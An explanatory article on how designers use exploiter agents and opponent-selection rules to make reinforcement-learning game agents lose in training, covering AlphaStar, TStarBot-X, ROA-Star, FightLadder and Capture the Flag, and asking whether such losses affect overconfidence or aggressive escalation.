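# Engineered defeats in multi-agent training and their effect on overconfidence and dominance

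## Why designers make learning agents lose

An engineered defeat is a loss that a designer makes likely by choosing the opponent or environment a learning program faces in training. The practice comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program (an "agent") improves by trial and error. Designers adopted it to find and remove weaknesses in agents that play competitive games. Much less evidence exists on whether such losses could also reduce an agent's learned tendency to overrate its chances or to dominate others.

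In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of agent to play the fighting game Street Fighter II, with the same character, Ryu, on both sides. Their best agent reached 1682 on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. This was higher than every other agent in the comparison and the game's built-in opponent, which was rated 1541. They then froze this agent and trained a new one, an exploiter, whose only task was to beat it. The exploiter won about 94% of the matches.

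The designers wanted this loss because the opponent, built to look for weaknesses, exposed one that the rating had hidden. During training, an agent can also learn from such losses. At one stage, an exploiter had a high probability of beating every saved earlier version of the main agent, the one whose job is to beat all opponents. The current main agent, which had trained further in a group that included such exploiters, beat that exploiter.

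An exploiter can win without playing the game well. In the simulated game *Kick and Defend*, one humanoid figure shoots at a goal and another guards it. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes a goalkeeper, trained to beat a particular shooter, that never stands up. It wins by lying in positions that cause the shooter to take poor actions, although a robust shooter could easily score. Most of the beaten agents coped well with unfamiliar observations that weren't optimised against them, so variety alone would probably not have exposed the fault.

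### Reward, policy and value

At each step of a game, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. Its policy is the learned rule for picking actions, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every available action. In the simplest scoring scheme, the agent receives a reward only when the match ends, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training raises the probability of actions that lead to a better result than predicted and lowers the probability of those that lead to a worse one.

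The expectation comes from the value function, the agent's learned estimate of the reward it will get from a given situation. With rewards of +1 and −1, a value converts directly into a chance of winning. If *p* is the probability of a win, the expected reward is

*V* = *p* × (+1) + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1,

and so *p* = (*V* + 1)/2. A value of 0.6 stands for an 80% chance of winning, and a value of 0 for an even chance. Where a game allows draws, worth 0, the same formula counts a draw as half a win.

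If an agent estimates 0.6 at some point in a match and then loses, the result, −1, is 1.6 below the estimate. Training then lowers both the estimate for similar situations and the probability of the actions the agent took. A win, which counts as 1, would have exceeded the estimate by only 0.4. An unexpected loss thus produces a much larger correction than an expected win, which is part of the reason designers find unexpected losses useful. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used this general arrangement for AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Its value function learned to predict the result of the match, and training used those predictions to update the policy.

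In a two-player game, the value of a position is always relative to the opponent. The same position may be worth 0.6 against one opponent and −0.9 against another, so the results an agent learns to expect depend on which opponents it meets in training.

### How self-play goes in circles

The easiest way to supply a learning agent with opponents is self-play, in which the agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so the opposition improves as it does. IBM's backgammon program TD-Gammon used self-play in 1992. The method's main defect is easiest to see in rock-paper-scissors, an example that DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) also uses.

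If an agent that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors trains against a copy of itself, it learns to always play paper. The next agent learns to play scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. Each new agent appears to improve because it wins every game against the one before it, but after three rounds of training the strategy is back where it began.

In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can beat a policy that picks each option at random one time in three. Game theorists call a pair of such policies a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. A policy's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent would earn against it than at equilibrium. An agent that plays rock half of the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, loses an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game to an opponent that always plays paper. The opponent would earn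 nothing at equilibrium, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25. An agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1.

Larger games contain the same cycles. Vinyals and colleagues compared all the agents saved during AlphaStar's training with each other and counted triples in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at least 70% of the time. They found around 3,000,000 that involved at least one exploiter and around 200 that involved only main agents. Part of that gap may exist because many more triples contain an exploiter, but with so many cycles found, the game itself is almost certainly full of them. In a more recent example, the poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) cycles through strategy profiles as it trains, and its designers keep a store of its past versions as opponents.

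The standard remedy for cycling is to train the agent against its past versions. In fictitious self-play, the agent plays against a mixture of all its earlier policies. Once the mixture includes rock, paper and scissors, no single option beats it. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium.

A second problem remains even when the agent trains against old opponents. Suppose neither copy of the agent ever tries scissors. Paper beats rock, so both copies settle on paper and draw every game. The pool of past versions holds only rock and paper, and always playing paper is the best available policy against that pool. The value function correctly predicts an even result against the current copy, but the first opponent to play scissors will win every game.

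In rock-paper-scissors, every move is easy to discover. In StarCraft, a winning strategy may require a precise sequence of thousands of steps, which Vinyals and colleagues consider highly unlikely to be found by naive exploration. DeepMind reports that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents in this game, so it added exploiters, agents whose reward depends on finding strategies the main agent has never had to counter.

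The finished AlphaStar had a habit of using a single unit to plug a planned gap in its defensive wall of buildings, as it did in a sample match described in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*. Oriol Vinyals, one of its developers, attributed this to ordinary reinforcement learning but "especially" to the exploiters. His explanation fits the purpose of the method, but it comes from an interview, not a controlled comparison.

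### Three things a loss might improve

Calling an agent that has learned from defeat "humbler" conflates robustness, overconfidence and what can be called a dominance drive, each of which needs its own measurement.

Robustness is the ability to keep performing well against unfamiliar or hostile opponents. Designers can measure it by freezing the agent, training a new adversary against it until the adversary stops improving, and recording the agent's win rate. Average results against familiar opponents are a poor substitute. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar, trained it for ten days and tested it against all the agents saved from two training runs. It won 70.2% of its games on average, but 1% against the opponent that beat it most often.

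By this measure, the gains in Street Fighter were small. An exploiter beat an agent trained only against the built-in opponent about 99% of the time and the best-rated agent 94% of the time. An exploiter can miss weaknesses, so Li and colleagues also had people play against the agents. Some simple tactics, such as a defensive posture with well-timed low kicks, beat the agents rather consistently.

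Overconfidence is the amount by which an agent's estimated chance of success exceeds its actual rate of success. For a set of matches,

overconfidence = mean estimated win probability − actual win rate.

The value function at the start of each match gives the estimate. The paper-playing agent above has an overconfidence of zero against its own copy, because it expects an even result and gets one. Against an opponent that plays scissors, it still expects an even result but loses every time, so its overconfidence is 0.5. The figure therefore means little unless the opponents are specified. An average can also hide errors that cancel out, as when an agent overrates itself against strong opponents and underrates itself against weak ones. Detecting such errors requires a calibration test, which compares estimated probabilities with observed frequencies.

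Win rates, Elo ratings and exploitability do not contain this information. All of them count results, and none involves the agent's own estimate.

A dominance drive is harder to identify. Here it means a tendency to contest and escalate that extends to new opponents and persists when yielding would bring a better outcome. The last condition matters because escalation is often the right choice. In the Hawk–Dove game, a standard model of animal conflict, two animals want the same resource, and each can either escalate to a fight (Hawk) or give way if the other escalates (Dove). *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) explains that evolution favours escalating every time if the resource is worth more than the harm from injury, and a random mixture of the two if it is worth less. An agent that always fights for valuable resources may therefore be making good decisions rather than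 showing a dominance drive.

Take a prize worth 4, an injury that costs 10, and an opponent that is certain to fight back. Yielding earns 0. If the agent has a probability *p* of winning, escalating earns on average

4*p* − 10(1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* exceeds 10/14, or about 71%. At even odds the agent loses 3 points per fight. The measure of a dominance drive is the share of such contests, against opponents the agent has never met, in which it escalates although yielding pays better.

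By the same arithmetic, overconfidence can look like dominance. An agent that puts its chances at 80% when they are really 50% expects to gain 1.2 points from a fight, so it escalates. It should stop escalating once its estimate is corrected. If it still escalates when it puts its chances at 50%, the estimate is not the cause. A careful test would therefore record the agent's estimate alongside its choice.

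Most games used in this research cannot provide the test because they score a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Surrender scores the same as defeat, so an agent never does better by yielding than by fighting on. Aggressive play is also weak evidence. Li and colleagues found that a reward at the end of the match was too sparse to learn from, so they added rewards for damage inflicted and penalties for damage received. They note that the user can set an agent's aggressiveness by changing these weights. A fighter that attacks constantly may therefore be responding to these rewards rather than showing a more general tendency.

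The measures can diverge. Suppose a designer trains an agent against exploiters for a month and tests it before and after. Each test uses a new adversary produced by the same procedure, and the escalation test includes only contests in which the agent would do better to yield.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against a newly trained adversary | 10% | 40% |
| Mean estimated win probability in those matches | 60% | 90% |
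| Overconfidence | 50 points | 50 points |
| Escalation rate against new opponents | 70% | 70% |

The agent wins four times as many matches against a hostile newcomer, as the designer intended, but it is still as overconfident as before. It may have fixed the weaknesses its training opponents had found and begun to beat nearly all of them. Its value function would then have learned to predict victory, correctly in training, and made the same prediction against the newcomer, which it had not met there. The escalation rate has not changed because no training match rewarded giving way.

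The opposite result is just as possible. If training corrects the value function but doesn't change the policy, the agent becomes less overconfident but keeps losing to the same tricks.

### The winner effect and the loser effect

The idea that defeat might curb dominance comes from the study of animals. Winning a contest can raise an individual's tendency to win later ones (the winner effect), and losing can lower it (the loser effect). As Leimar and McNamara define them, both effects extend to new opponents, so the loser effect is more than learning to avoid one particular rival. The effects are common in animals but not universal. Strong individuals also tend to win repeatedly, so to show that the result itself changes later contests, an experimenter has to separate it from the fighter's ability, for instance by arranging who wins.

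Some biologists now model how dominance hierarchies form with mechanisms similar to reinforcement learning, so the comparison with artificial agents has a literal basis. If winning makes such a learner more dominant, an agent that wins almost all its training matches might develop a habit of escalating, and scheduled losses might curb that habit.

Robustness training, however, aims for nearly the opposite of the loser effect. A designer who adds an exploiter wants each defeat to make the agent more likely to win the next such match, whereas a loser effect would make it less likely to win, even against opponents it should beat. An agent that yields more often after defeat may be less dominant, but it may also be worse at judging when to fight. Scheduled losses would help only if they reduced escalation where yielding is the better choice without reducing it where fighting is.

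## The StarCraft league and its exploiter agents

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. It has three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, each with its own units. To train AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues ran twelve learning agents in parallel for 44 days. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Only the main agents had to play well against every opponent.

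All twelve agents started from networks that had learned to imitate recorded games between people. During training, the system regularly saved copies of the agents. These copies no longer learned but stayed in the league as opponents, and there were almost 900 of them by the end.

Every agent in the league earns the same reward for winning, whereas in DeepMind's earlier Capture the Flag populations the agents' internal rewards evolved. The agent types differ only in which opponents they play, when the system freezes a copy of them and how likely they are to start over. A main exploiter becomes a specialist because its only opponents are the main agents.

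| | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% self-play, 50% past players of all types, 15% forgotten players and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with some games against their older copies if it wins less than 20% of the time | When it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Each time a copy joins |
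| League exploiter | Past players of all types | When it beats every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance each time a copy joins |

A main exploiter looks for flaws in the current main agents. If it loses nearly every game, it has few wins to learn from, so it also practises against older, easier copies of them. A league exploiter looks for a strategy that no player in the league can beat. That strategy may be easy to counter, since main exploiters do not target league exploiters. DeepMind compares these agents to friends who help a player practise against a particular strategy instead of trying to beat every possible opponent.

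Starting over makes an exploiter more likely to find a new trick rather than refine its old one. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), who tried to reproduce AlphaStar at a smaller scale in *TStarBot-X*, calculated that main exploiters started over about once a day and league exploiters about every two days.

The main agents play 15% of their games against opponents that have exposed a fault. These are past main exploiters and "forgotten" players, which are older main agents that the current one can no longer beat. When there are no such opponents, those games go to self-play.

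### Choosing opponents by how often they win

Most of a main agent's games outside self-play depend on a rule called prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP). Drawing every past opponent equally often, as ordinary fictitious self-play does, wastes many games on opponents the agent already beats almost every time. PFSP gives each opponent a weight *f*(*x*), where *x* is the agent's chance of beating it. The probability of drawing an opponent is

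*f*(*x*) for that opponent ÷ the sum of *f*(*x*) over all candidates.

AlphaStar uses two weightings to choose opponents, where *x* is the agent's probability of beating a given opponent. The hard weighting, (1 − *x*)^*p* with *p* above zero, favours opponents that usually beat the agent, and a larger *p* favours them more strongly. It gives zero weight to an opponent that the agent always beats. The variance weighting, *x*(1 − *x*), is largest for an even match and zero when either side always wins.

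Suppose the league holds three opponents, which the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With *p* = 2, the hard weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64 (total 0.90). The variance weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16 (total 0.50). Each opponent's share of games is its weight divided by the total for that weighting.

| Chance of beating the opponent | Uniform sampling | Hard weighting, *p* = 2 | Variance weighting |
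|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% of games | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |
| **Expected win rate** | **53%** | **29%** | **48%** |

The agent is equally good in all three columns, but it loses 71% of its games under the hard weighting instead of 47%. If it also played 35% of its games against current main agents and won half of those, it would win about 36% of all its training games (0.35 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.29).

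Vinyals and colleagues made the hard weighting the default because a high average can hide a serious weakness. An agent that always beats 99 opponents and always loses to one has an average win rate of 99%. It would play the opponent it loses to in only 1% of its games under uniform sampling, but in all of them under the hard weighting. The aim is roughly to maximise the agent's worst result instead of its average.

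The hard weighting can also match an agent with opponents too strong for it to learn from. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore use the variance weighting, which favours opponents near their own level.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the league removed to find out which ones mattered. These experiments used one map, one race (Protoss against Protoss) and a limit of 10 billion steps. The basic version had only main agents, which split their games evenly between self-play and PFSP.

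The main agents reached an Elo rating of 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters, and 1,824 with both main and league exploiters. The test opponents included early exploiters from the full league, so agents trained with exploiters were better prepared for them. Each addition also increased the number of learning agents in the league. The paper does not report a version with extra main agents in place of the exploiters, so some of the gain may have come from a larger and more varied pool.

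A second measure, relative population performance, compares whole leagues. It takes the mixture of members from each league that is hardest to exploit, and the score is the expected result when the two mixtures play each other. This score rose from 6% to 35% with main exploiters and to 62% with league exploiters. This larger gain cannot be credited to the main agents alone, because the mixture can include exploiters.

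How an agent chose its opponents also affected how much it forgot. The measure of forgetting was each version's win rate against the past copy of itself that it had the most trouble beating, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
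| Half current self, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play gave almost the highest rating, but on average the agent lost more than half of its games against the past version it did worst against. Adding PFSP games removed most of this forgetting and slightly raised the rating. In this comparison, the harder opponents in PFSP mainly helped the agent keep its old skills, while self-play drove its progress.

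The full league gave less direct evidence of the same kind. Main agents improved against test opponents that each followed a set strategy and were not part of training. Main exploiters became less successful over time, which the authors took as another sign that the main agents were growing more robust.

AlphaStar then played on Battle.net, the game's public matchmaking service, where it reached the top rank, Grandmaster, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. It used anonymous accounts so that opponents wouldn't know they were playing AlphaStar, and the team stopped a mid-training test early when the anonymity failed. The team acknowledges that these conditions do not directly measure how well people could exploit the agent if they played it repeatedly.

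Huang and colleagues point to published recordings in which Grandmaster players still beat AlphaStar easily with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, an early attack with defensive towers built near the opponent's base. They attribute these losses partly to poor scouting, since AlphaStar rarely sent units to find out what its opponent was building. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player known as MaNa, said in DeepMind's announcement that he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

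### How AlphaStar learns from a lost match

A lost match usually contains some good moves. If training blamed every move for the result, it would discourage the good ones too. AlphaStar's policy therefore learns partly through what Vinyals and colleagues call an upgoing policy update, which assigns a return *G* to each action:

- If the agent's next action turns out at least as well as expected, *G* is the current reward plus the *G* of that next action.
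- Otherwise, *G* is the current reward plus the estimated value of the situation before that next action.

The update then compares *G*, rather than the final result, with the value estimated before the current action. *G* uses the real course of the match as long as the agent does better than expected. After the first move that turns out worse than expected, it uses an estimate instead of what actually happened.

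In a match with three decisions, an agent might start with a value of 0, an even chance of winning. A good opening raises the value to 0.4, a blunder lowers it to −0.6, and the agent then loses, which counts as −1. An update based only on the final result would compare −1 with 0 and discourage the good opening. The upgoing update stops the calculation for the opening before the blunder, so *G* is 0.4 and the opening becomes more likely. For the blunder, *G* is −0.6 against an earlier estimate of 0.4, so the update strongly discourages it.

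Under this rule, credit for a win can reach further back than blame for a loss. Suppose a poor opening lowers the value from 0 to −0.4, but the agent recovers to 0.2 and wins. Every move after the opening did better than expected, so the final result of +1 carries back to the opening, and the update encourages that poor move too. The update deliberately uses an optimistic estimate of what the agent could achieve if it avoided its later mistakes.

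Alongside the upgoing update, AlphaStar uses a more standard policy update called V-trace, which corrects for some of the games coming from slightly older versions of the agent. The value function learns from both wins and losses through a separate rule, TD(λ), which adjusts earlier estimates towards later estimates and results. Agents trained against a fixed set of ten early league exploiters had an average win rate of 49% with V-trace alone, 73% with TD(λ) added and 82% with the upgoing update as well.

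Under these rules, a defeat is unlikely to discourage the agent from fighting in general. Most of the correction applies to moves that left the agent in a worse position than expected. If an attack improved the agent's position before a later mistake lost the match, the upgoing update makes that attack more likely.

### What the StarCraft results leave open

Vinyals and colleagues did not report whether AlphaStar's value estimates were calibrated, so their results cannot show whether exploiters made it less overconfident. The example with three opponents suggests that frequent defeats could even make an agent underconfident rather than accurate. A value function with no information about the opponent would learn to expect a 29% win rate under the hard weighting. Against the same opponents in equal numbers, the agent would win 53% of its games, so the estimate would be 24 percentage points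 too low.

During training, AlphaStar's value function received the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own. Without the opponent's observations, the average win rate in a test against fixed opponents was 22% instead of 82%. The policy doesn't need the value function after training, so in a match against a person, observers would have to infer any overconfidence from the agent's choices.

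The paper also contains no test of aggression outside StarCraft. Even within the game, aggressive play would be hard to attribute to the league, because AlphaStar received extra rewards for following human build orders and a penalty for straying from human-like play. An attacking style could therefore have come from the human recordings.

The closest evidence on AlphaStar's judgement in a fight is an impression from Dario Wünsch (TLO), a professional player who advised the project and is one of the paper's authors. He said in DeepMind's announcement that AlphaStar "knows exactly when to engage or disengage with its opponent". An agent with a strong tendency to dominate could show the same restraint, because retreating from one battle is often the best way to win the match. StarCraft's scoring never rewards giving up the match, so the game cannot be used to test for a dominance drive.

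### When exploiters stop winning

AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful over time, perhaps because the main agents became harder to beat. But the exploiters may also have become too weak relative to the main agents to find their remaining faults. Two later attempts to reproduce the league suggest that this second explanation matters.

Han and colleagues copied AlphaStar's arrangement with far less computing power. They used one race, Zerg, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a few types of unit. An exploiter that restarted from the imitation network had too little time to catch up with a main agent that never restarted, so the main agent could keep beating its exploiters without becoming especially robust.

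Their main remedy was to change where exploiters begin:

- **Specific exploiters** start from a network trained on recordings of one strategy or unit type, so each searches in a different direction.
- **Evolutionary exploiters** continue from the earlier exploiter with the best record against the main agent.
- **Adaptive evolutionary exploiters** continue from an earlier exploiter that beats the main agent 20% to 50% of the time, and choose the one closest to an even match.

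When the evolutionary exploiters' training periods were too short, several strong exploiters with similar strategies joined the league in quick succession. The paper reports that this caused "a sharp change" in the main agent's "value", probably meaning its value function. This observation comes from trial runs and has no published measurements, but it suggests that a burst of similar defeats can distort an agent's expectations. The main experiment used adaptive exploiters instead, which supplied opponents of comparable strength and kept training more stable.

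In week-long experiments with equal computing power, the new exploiters produced a stronger main agent than the copy of AlphaStar's league did. The final system, TStarBot-X, also used hand-written rules for a few critical situations and a method that kept each new version close to the previous one. After up to 57 days of training, it won all 24 games against two players ranked Master and 11 of 12 against two ranked Grandmaster. Because the system also used these other methods, we can't tell how much of that record is due to the exploiters.

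Huang and colleagues also saw exploiters lose their effect late in training when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league. To fix this, their system, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a particular strategy to pursue. One kind starts from the latest main agent and refines a strategy that the main agent already wins with often, to expose errors in the main agent's control of its units. Another starts from the imitation network and learns a strategy that the main agent carries out badly, to expose gaps in the main agent's planning. Each exploiter keeps its strategy until its next restart, so it has time to become good at it.

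After ten days of training, ROA-Star won an average of 84.1% of its games against the saved agents of both leagues, compared with 70.2% for the rebuilt AlphaStar. Their win rates against the agents that beat them most often were 44% and 1%, respectively. Better exploiters therefore seem to improve an agent's worst result much more than its average, although ROA-Star also differed from the rebuilt AlphaStar in a second way.

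That second change helps ROA-Star infer the opponent's hidden strategy and rewards it for scouting. In a separate experiment, it raised the agent's win rate against an attack with Stalkers, a Protoss unit, from 22% to 52%. The gains against three other strategies were between 6 and 10 percentage points. Some defeats evidently came more from missing information than from bad habits, and more losses in training would be a slow way to teach the agent to get that information.

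The same team ran the repeated-play test that AlphaStar's evaluation had lacked. Three professionals each played 20 games against ROA-Star and were encouraged to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 12 games against one and 10 against each of the other two. It took an early lead over all three, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Huang and colleagues consider it robust because none of the players found a strategy that beat it consistently. However, 20 games may have been too few to show how far its win rate would fall.

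### Using the agent's own estimates against it

An ordinary exploiter finds out whether it has succeeded only when a match ends. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, speed this up by giving the exploiter access to the main agent's own estimate of its prospects. After each step, the exploiter's reward is

match reward − *α* × *γ* × the main agent's estimate for its best available action.

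Here *γ*, the discount factor, is slightly below 1, and *α* sets the weight of the main agent's estimate. The exploiter therefore does better when it creates situations in which the main agent's estimate predicts a loss. The added term is zero at the end of a match.

Bairamian and colleagues expect the main agent's estimates to be inaccurate, because it is frozen and can't adapt to the exploiter's new strategy. They therefore set *α* to only 0.01 in their largest experiment. A test in Connect 4 supports this caution. An agent that learned only from its opponent's imperfect evaluation ended with an average score of about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game. An agent that learned from the real result and a small amount of the opponent's evaluation learned faster than one that used the result alone.

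The method has a drawback if the aim is to reduce overconfidence. An overconfident agent gives itself a high chance of winning in positions it's about to lose. The extra term then makes the exploiter's best positions look bad. It steers the exploiter towards weaknesses that already lower the main agent's value estimate, and only the match result steers it towards the others. Bairamian and colleagues did not test this, since their goal was faster training.

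Their largest experiment used For Honor, a commercial game in which two knights duel with swords. They trained four main agents with the same reward, each against a different type of exploiter. The standard type received a reward only for winning, the aggressive type also gained reward for each hit it landed, and the defensive type lost reward for each hit it took. The fourth type was the minimax exploiter. They then took the best of three training runs for each type and had the resulting main agents fight each other in 1,000 duels per pairing.

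The main agent trained against minimax exploiters won 80% of its duels against the standard-trained agent, 70% against the defensive-trained one and 66% against the aggressive-trained one. The aggressive-trained agent came second, beating the standard-trained one 76% of the time and the defensive-trained one 79% of the time. The comparison covers only each method's best run, so the gaps could differ over many runs.

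This experiment nearly tests whether the opponents' style affects an agent's own aggression, because the four main agents had identical rewards and only their exploiters differed. The published results are win rates, so they do not show whether the agent that faced aggressive exploiters became more aggressive or learned to punish reckless attacks. Counting the attacks each agent started from a losing position would help distinguish the two.

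### Smaller leagues and weaker opponents

Later designers often keep only part of AlphaStar's league, usually to save computation. In *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained teams for a simulated football game with a main agent and one exploiter that restarts every generation. They dropped the league exploiter for this reason, as Bairamian and colleagues also did in For Honor. League exploiters added 131 Elo points on top of main exploiters in AlphaStar's simplified experiments, so dropping them may leave more weaknesses undiscovered.

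An exploiter can also help an agent explore. In *Nash-DQN-Exploiter*, a method for two-player games described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main agent calculates an equilibrium strategy from its estimates of the value of each pair of moves. The exploiter keeps separate estimates and plays its best response to that strategy. This leads the main agent into situations that it handles badly and would otherwise reach only through occasional random moves.

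*Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) describes a scheme for training agents to plan race strategy. The scheme saves the learning agent whenever its Elo rating exceeds the current best by 10 points, and it draws opponents only from the top of the ranking. This keeps the competition strong, but an old strategy that would still beat the agent can drop out of the pool if its overall rating is low. AlphaStar's designers set aside games against such opponents.

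Training with varied partners does not always make agents better at cooperating with new ones. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) tested a league-inspired method in which agents trained with a rotating set of partners that differed in design and learning method. These agents did not coordinate with new partners significantly better than agents from plain training did. The study used one cooperative task and no exploiters, so it provides little evidence about competitive leagues.

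*AlphaExploitem* trains a poker agent for nearly the opposite of an engineered defeat. The agent plays against a league of strong opponents and its own past versions, but also against simple opponents with obvious faults. One, the "maniac", raises the bet in 95% of its decisions, and another, the "folder", gives up in 95% of them. The agent also receives a record of earlier hands against the same opponent, so it can adjust to that opponent's habits.

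Its designers tested it on two small versions of poker. In the larger, Leduc Hold'em, it won about 1.10 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand against the weak opponents from its training and 1.16 against weak opponents that were new to it. When it couldn't see the record of earlier hands, its winnings dropped to 0.54 and 0.52 respectively, about the level of a comparison agent that had trained only in the league. The full agent came close to breaking even against an equilibrium opponent.

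Poker is a better setting than StarCraft for studying dominance because a player can fold, which gives up the pot but avoids further losses. The AlphaExploitem results suggest that an agent can learn to exploit weak opponents without losing heavily to strong ones, as long as it can tell them apart. But average winnings do not show how often the agent raises when folding would pay better, so they cannot rule out a dominance drive.

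The weak opponents followed fixed rules and did not respond to being exploited, and the designers did not specifically evaluate the agent against opponents that adapt. They also expect good examples of weak play to be harder to construct for full-scale poker.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes reckless opponents in its training league. The learning agent races its own past versions 75% of the time and opponents from a fixed pool of 20 the rest of the time. Four of those 20 had trained only for fast lap times, with no awareness of other racers. They drive aggressively and take high risks, but unlike exploiters they do not target the learner's particular weaknesses. Regular races against them could teach an agent to give way when a collision is likely, or to force its own way through first. Researchers would have to examine the agent's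 choices in contested corners, as well as its finishing position, to find out which it had learned.

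## Capture the Flag populations with evolving internal rewards

In the StarCraft league, a defeat could change how an agent played but not what it was rewarded for. An earlier DeepMind project, described in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), let the rewards change as well. It trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena.

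Two teams of two players each try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Tagging an opponent sends them back to base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The agents received only the pixels on their screen and the points they scored, and the map changed from match to match.

As in Street Fighter, a reward at the end of the match was too sparse to learn from, because each player took 4,500 actions before receiving it. Training also discounted later rewards by 1% per step, at 15 steps a second, so a reward 30 seconds away counted for about 1% of its full value (0.99^450 ≈ 0.01), and one five minutes away for practically nothing.

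### Learning from points, selection by wins

The agents learned instead from 13 kinds of event in the game. Each agent had its own weights, which set the reward or penalty for each event. The designers chose whether each weight was positive or negative and drew its starting size at random. Some of the events are listed here with the points that Quake III itself awards for them.

| Event | Points in Quake III | Direction of the agent's own weight |
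|---|---|---|
| The agent captures a flag | 6 | Reward |
| The agent picks up the opponents' flag | 1 | Reward |
| The agent tags an opponent carrying a flag | 2 | Reward |
| The agent tags any other opponent | 1 | Reward |
| An opponent tags the agent | 0 | Penalty |
| The opponents capture a flag | 0 | Penalty |

Training then ran in two loops. In the inner loop, each agent learned from its own rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning. The outer loop, called population-based training, changed the weights on those rewards to make the agent's team more likely to win.

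The population had 30 agents, and each played about 450,000 matches. From time to time, the system used Elo ratings from training matches to compare an agent with another member of the population. If one was clearly stronger, the other copied its network, reward weights and other training settings. Each copied setting then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. The agent that had copied had to play 1,000 matches before its settings could change again, so that it had time to learn from the new rewards.

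The paper gives a threshold of 70% for copying. Its wording is ambiguous, but the system probably made the copy when the stronger agent had at least a 70% chance of winning. This chance refers to a team made up of two copies of one agent against two copies of the other, so the gap between their ratings counts twice. For agents rated 1,500 and 1,420, the stronger team's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−2 × 80/400)) ≈ 72%,

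and the weaker agent would copy the stronger one. If the stronger agent has a weight of 2 for tagging, the copy will usually inherit 2, but it may get 1.6 or 2.4. Should 2.4 lead to more wins, the copy's rating will rise and other agents will start to copy it in turn.

The match result is not one of the 13 events, so the inner loop penalises an agent for events such as an opponent's capture but never for the loss itself. In the outer loop, repeated losses lower the agent's rating until the system replaces that agent with an altered copy of a better one. The replaced agent's network is discarded, so it learns nothing from those last defeats.

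### Matches between agents of similar skill

To set up a match, the system picked one agent at random and then drew three others from the population. It gave each candidate a weight of

exp(−(*x* − 0.5)² / (2 × (1/6)²)),

where *x* is the first agent's chance of beating that candidate. The weight is 1 for an even match, 0.20 if the first agent wins 80% or 20% of the time, and 0.06 at 90% or 10%. Like AlphaStar's variance weighting, this favours opponents near the agent's own level. The system then divided the four agents into teams at random.

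In the StarCraft example, where the agent beats its three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, this rule would pair it with the evenly matched opponent 80% of the time. The agent would win about 47% of its games, compared with 29% under the hard weighting that Vinyals and colleagues used for AlphaStar.

Across the population, the loss rate is 50% under any matching rule, counting a draw as half a loss, because each match has as many losers as winners. Matching by skill keeps each agent's loss rate closer to 50%. The strongest agent still wins more than half of its matches because it has no equal to play, but it can't get thousands of easy wins against beginners.

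Such a record doesn't show whether the agent overrates its chances of winning. Its value function predicts its internal rewards over the next several seconds, not the result of the match, so the formula for turning a value into a chance of winning doesn't apply. To test for overconfidence, a researcher would first have to find the agent's estimate of its chances. Jaderberg and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read 200 facts about the game from the agent's internal state, such as whether it would soon be in the opponents' base. Another classifier might be able to read the result the agent expects, if its network represents one.

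### The rewards that evolved

The paper shows how three of the 13 weights changed during training. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large at first and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag both doubled relative to the other weights. Towards the end of training, the agents spent more time defending their own base, which is consistent with the larger penalty.

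A population whose members lost about half of their matches evolved a stronger reward for tagging opponents. Tagging stops an attack and can recover a stolen flag, so the stronger reward is not evidence of a dominance drive. Tagging a flag carrier has a separate reward weight, and an increase in that weight would be mainly defensive. Still, the result counts against the idea that regular defeat by itself weakens the rewards for confrontation. The outer loop keeps any reward that helps a team win, whether it encourages fighting or restraint.

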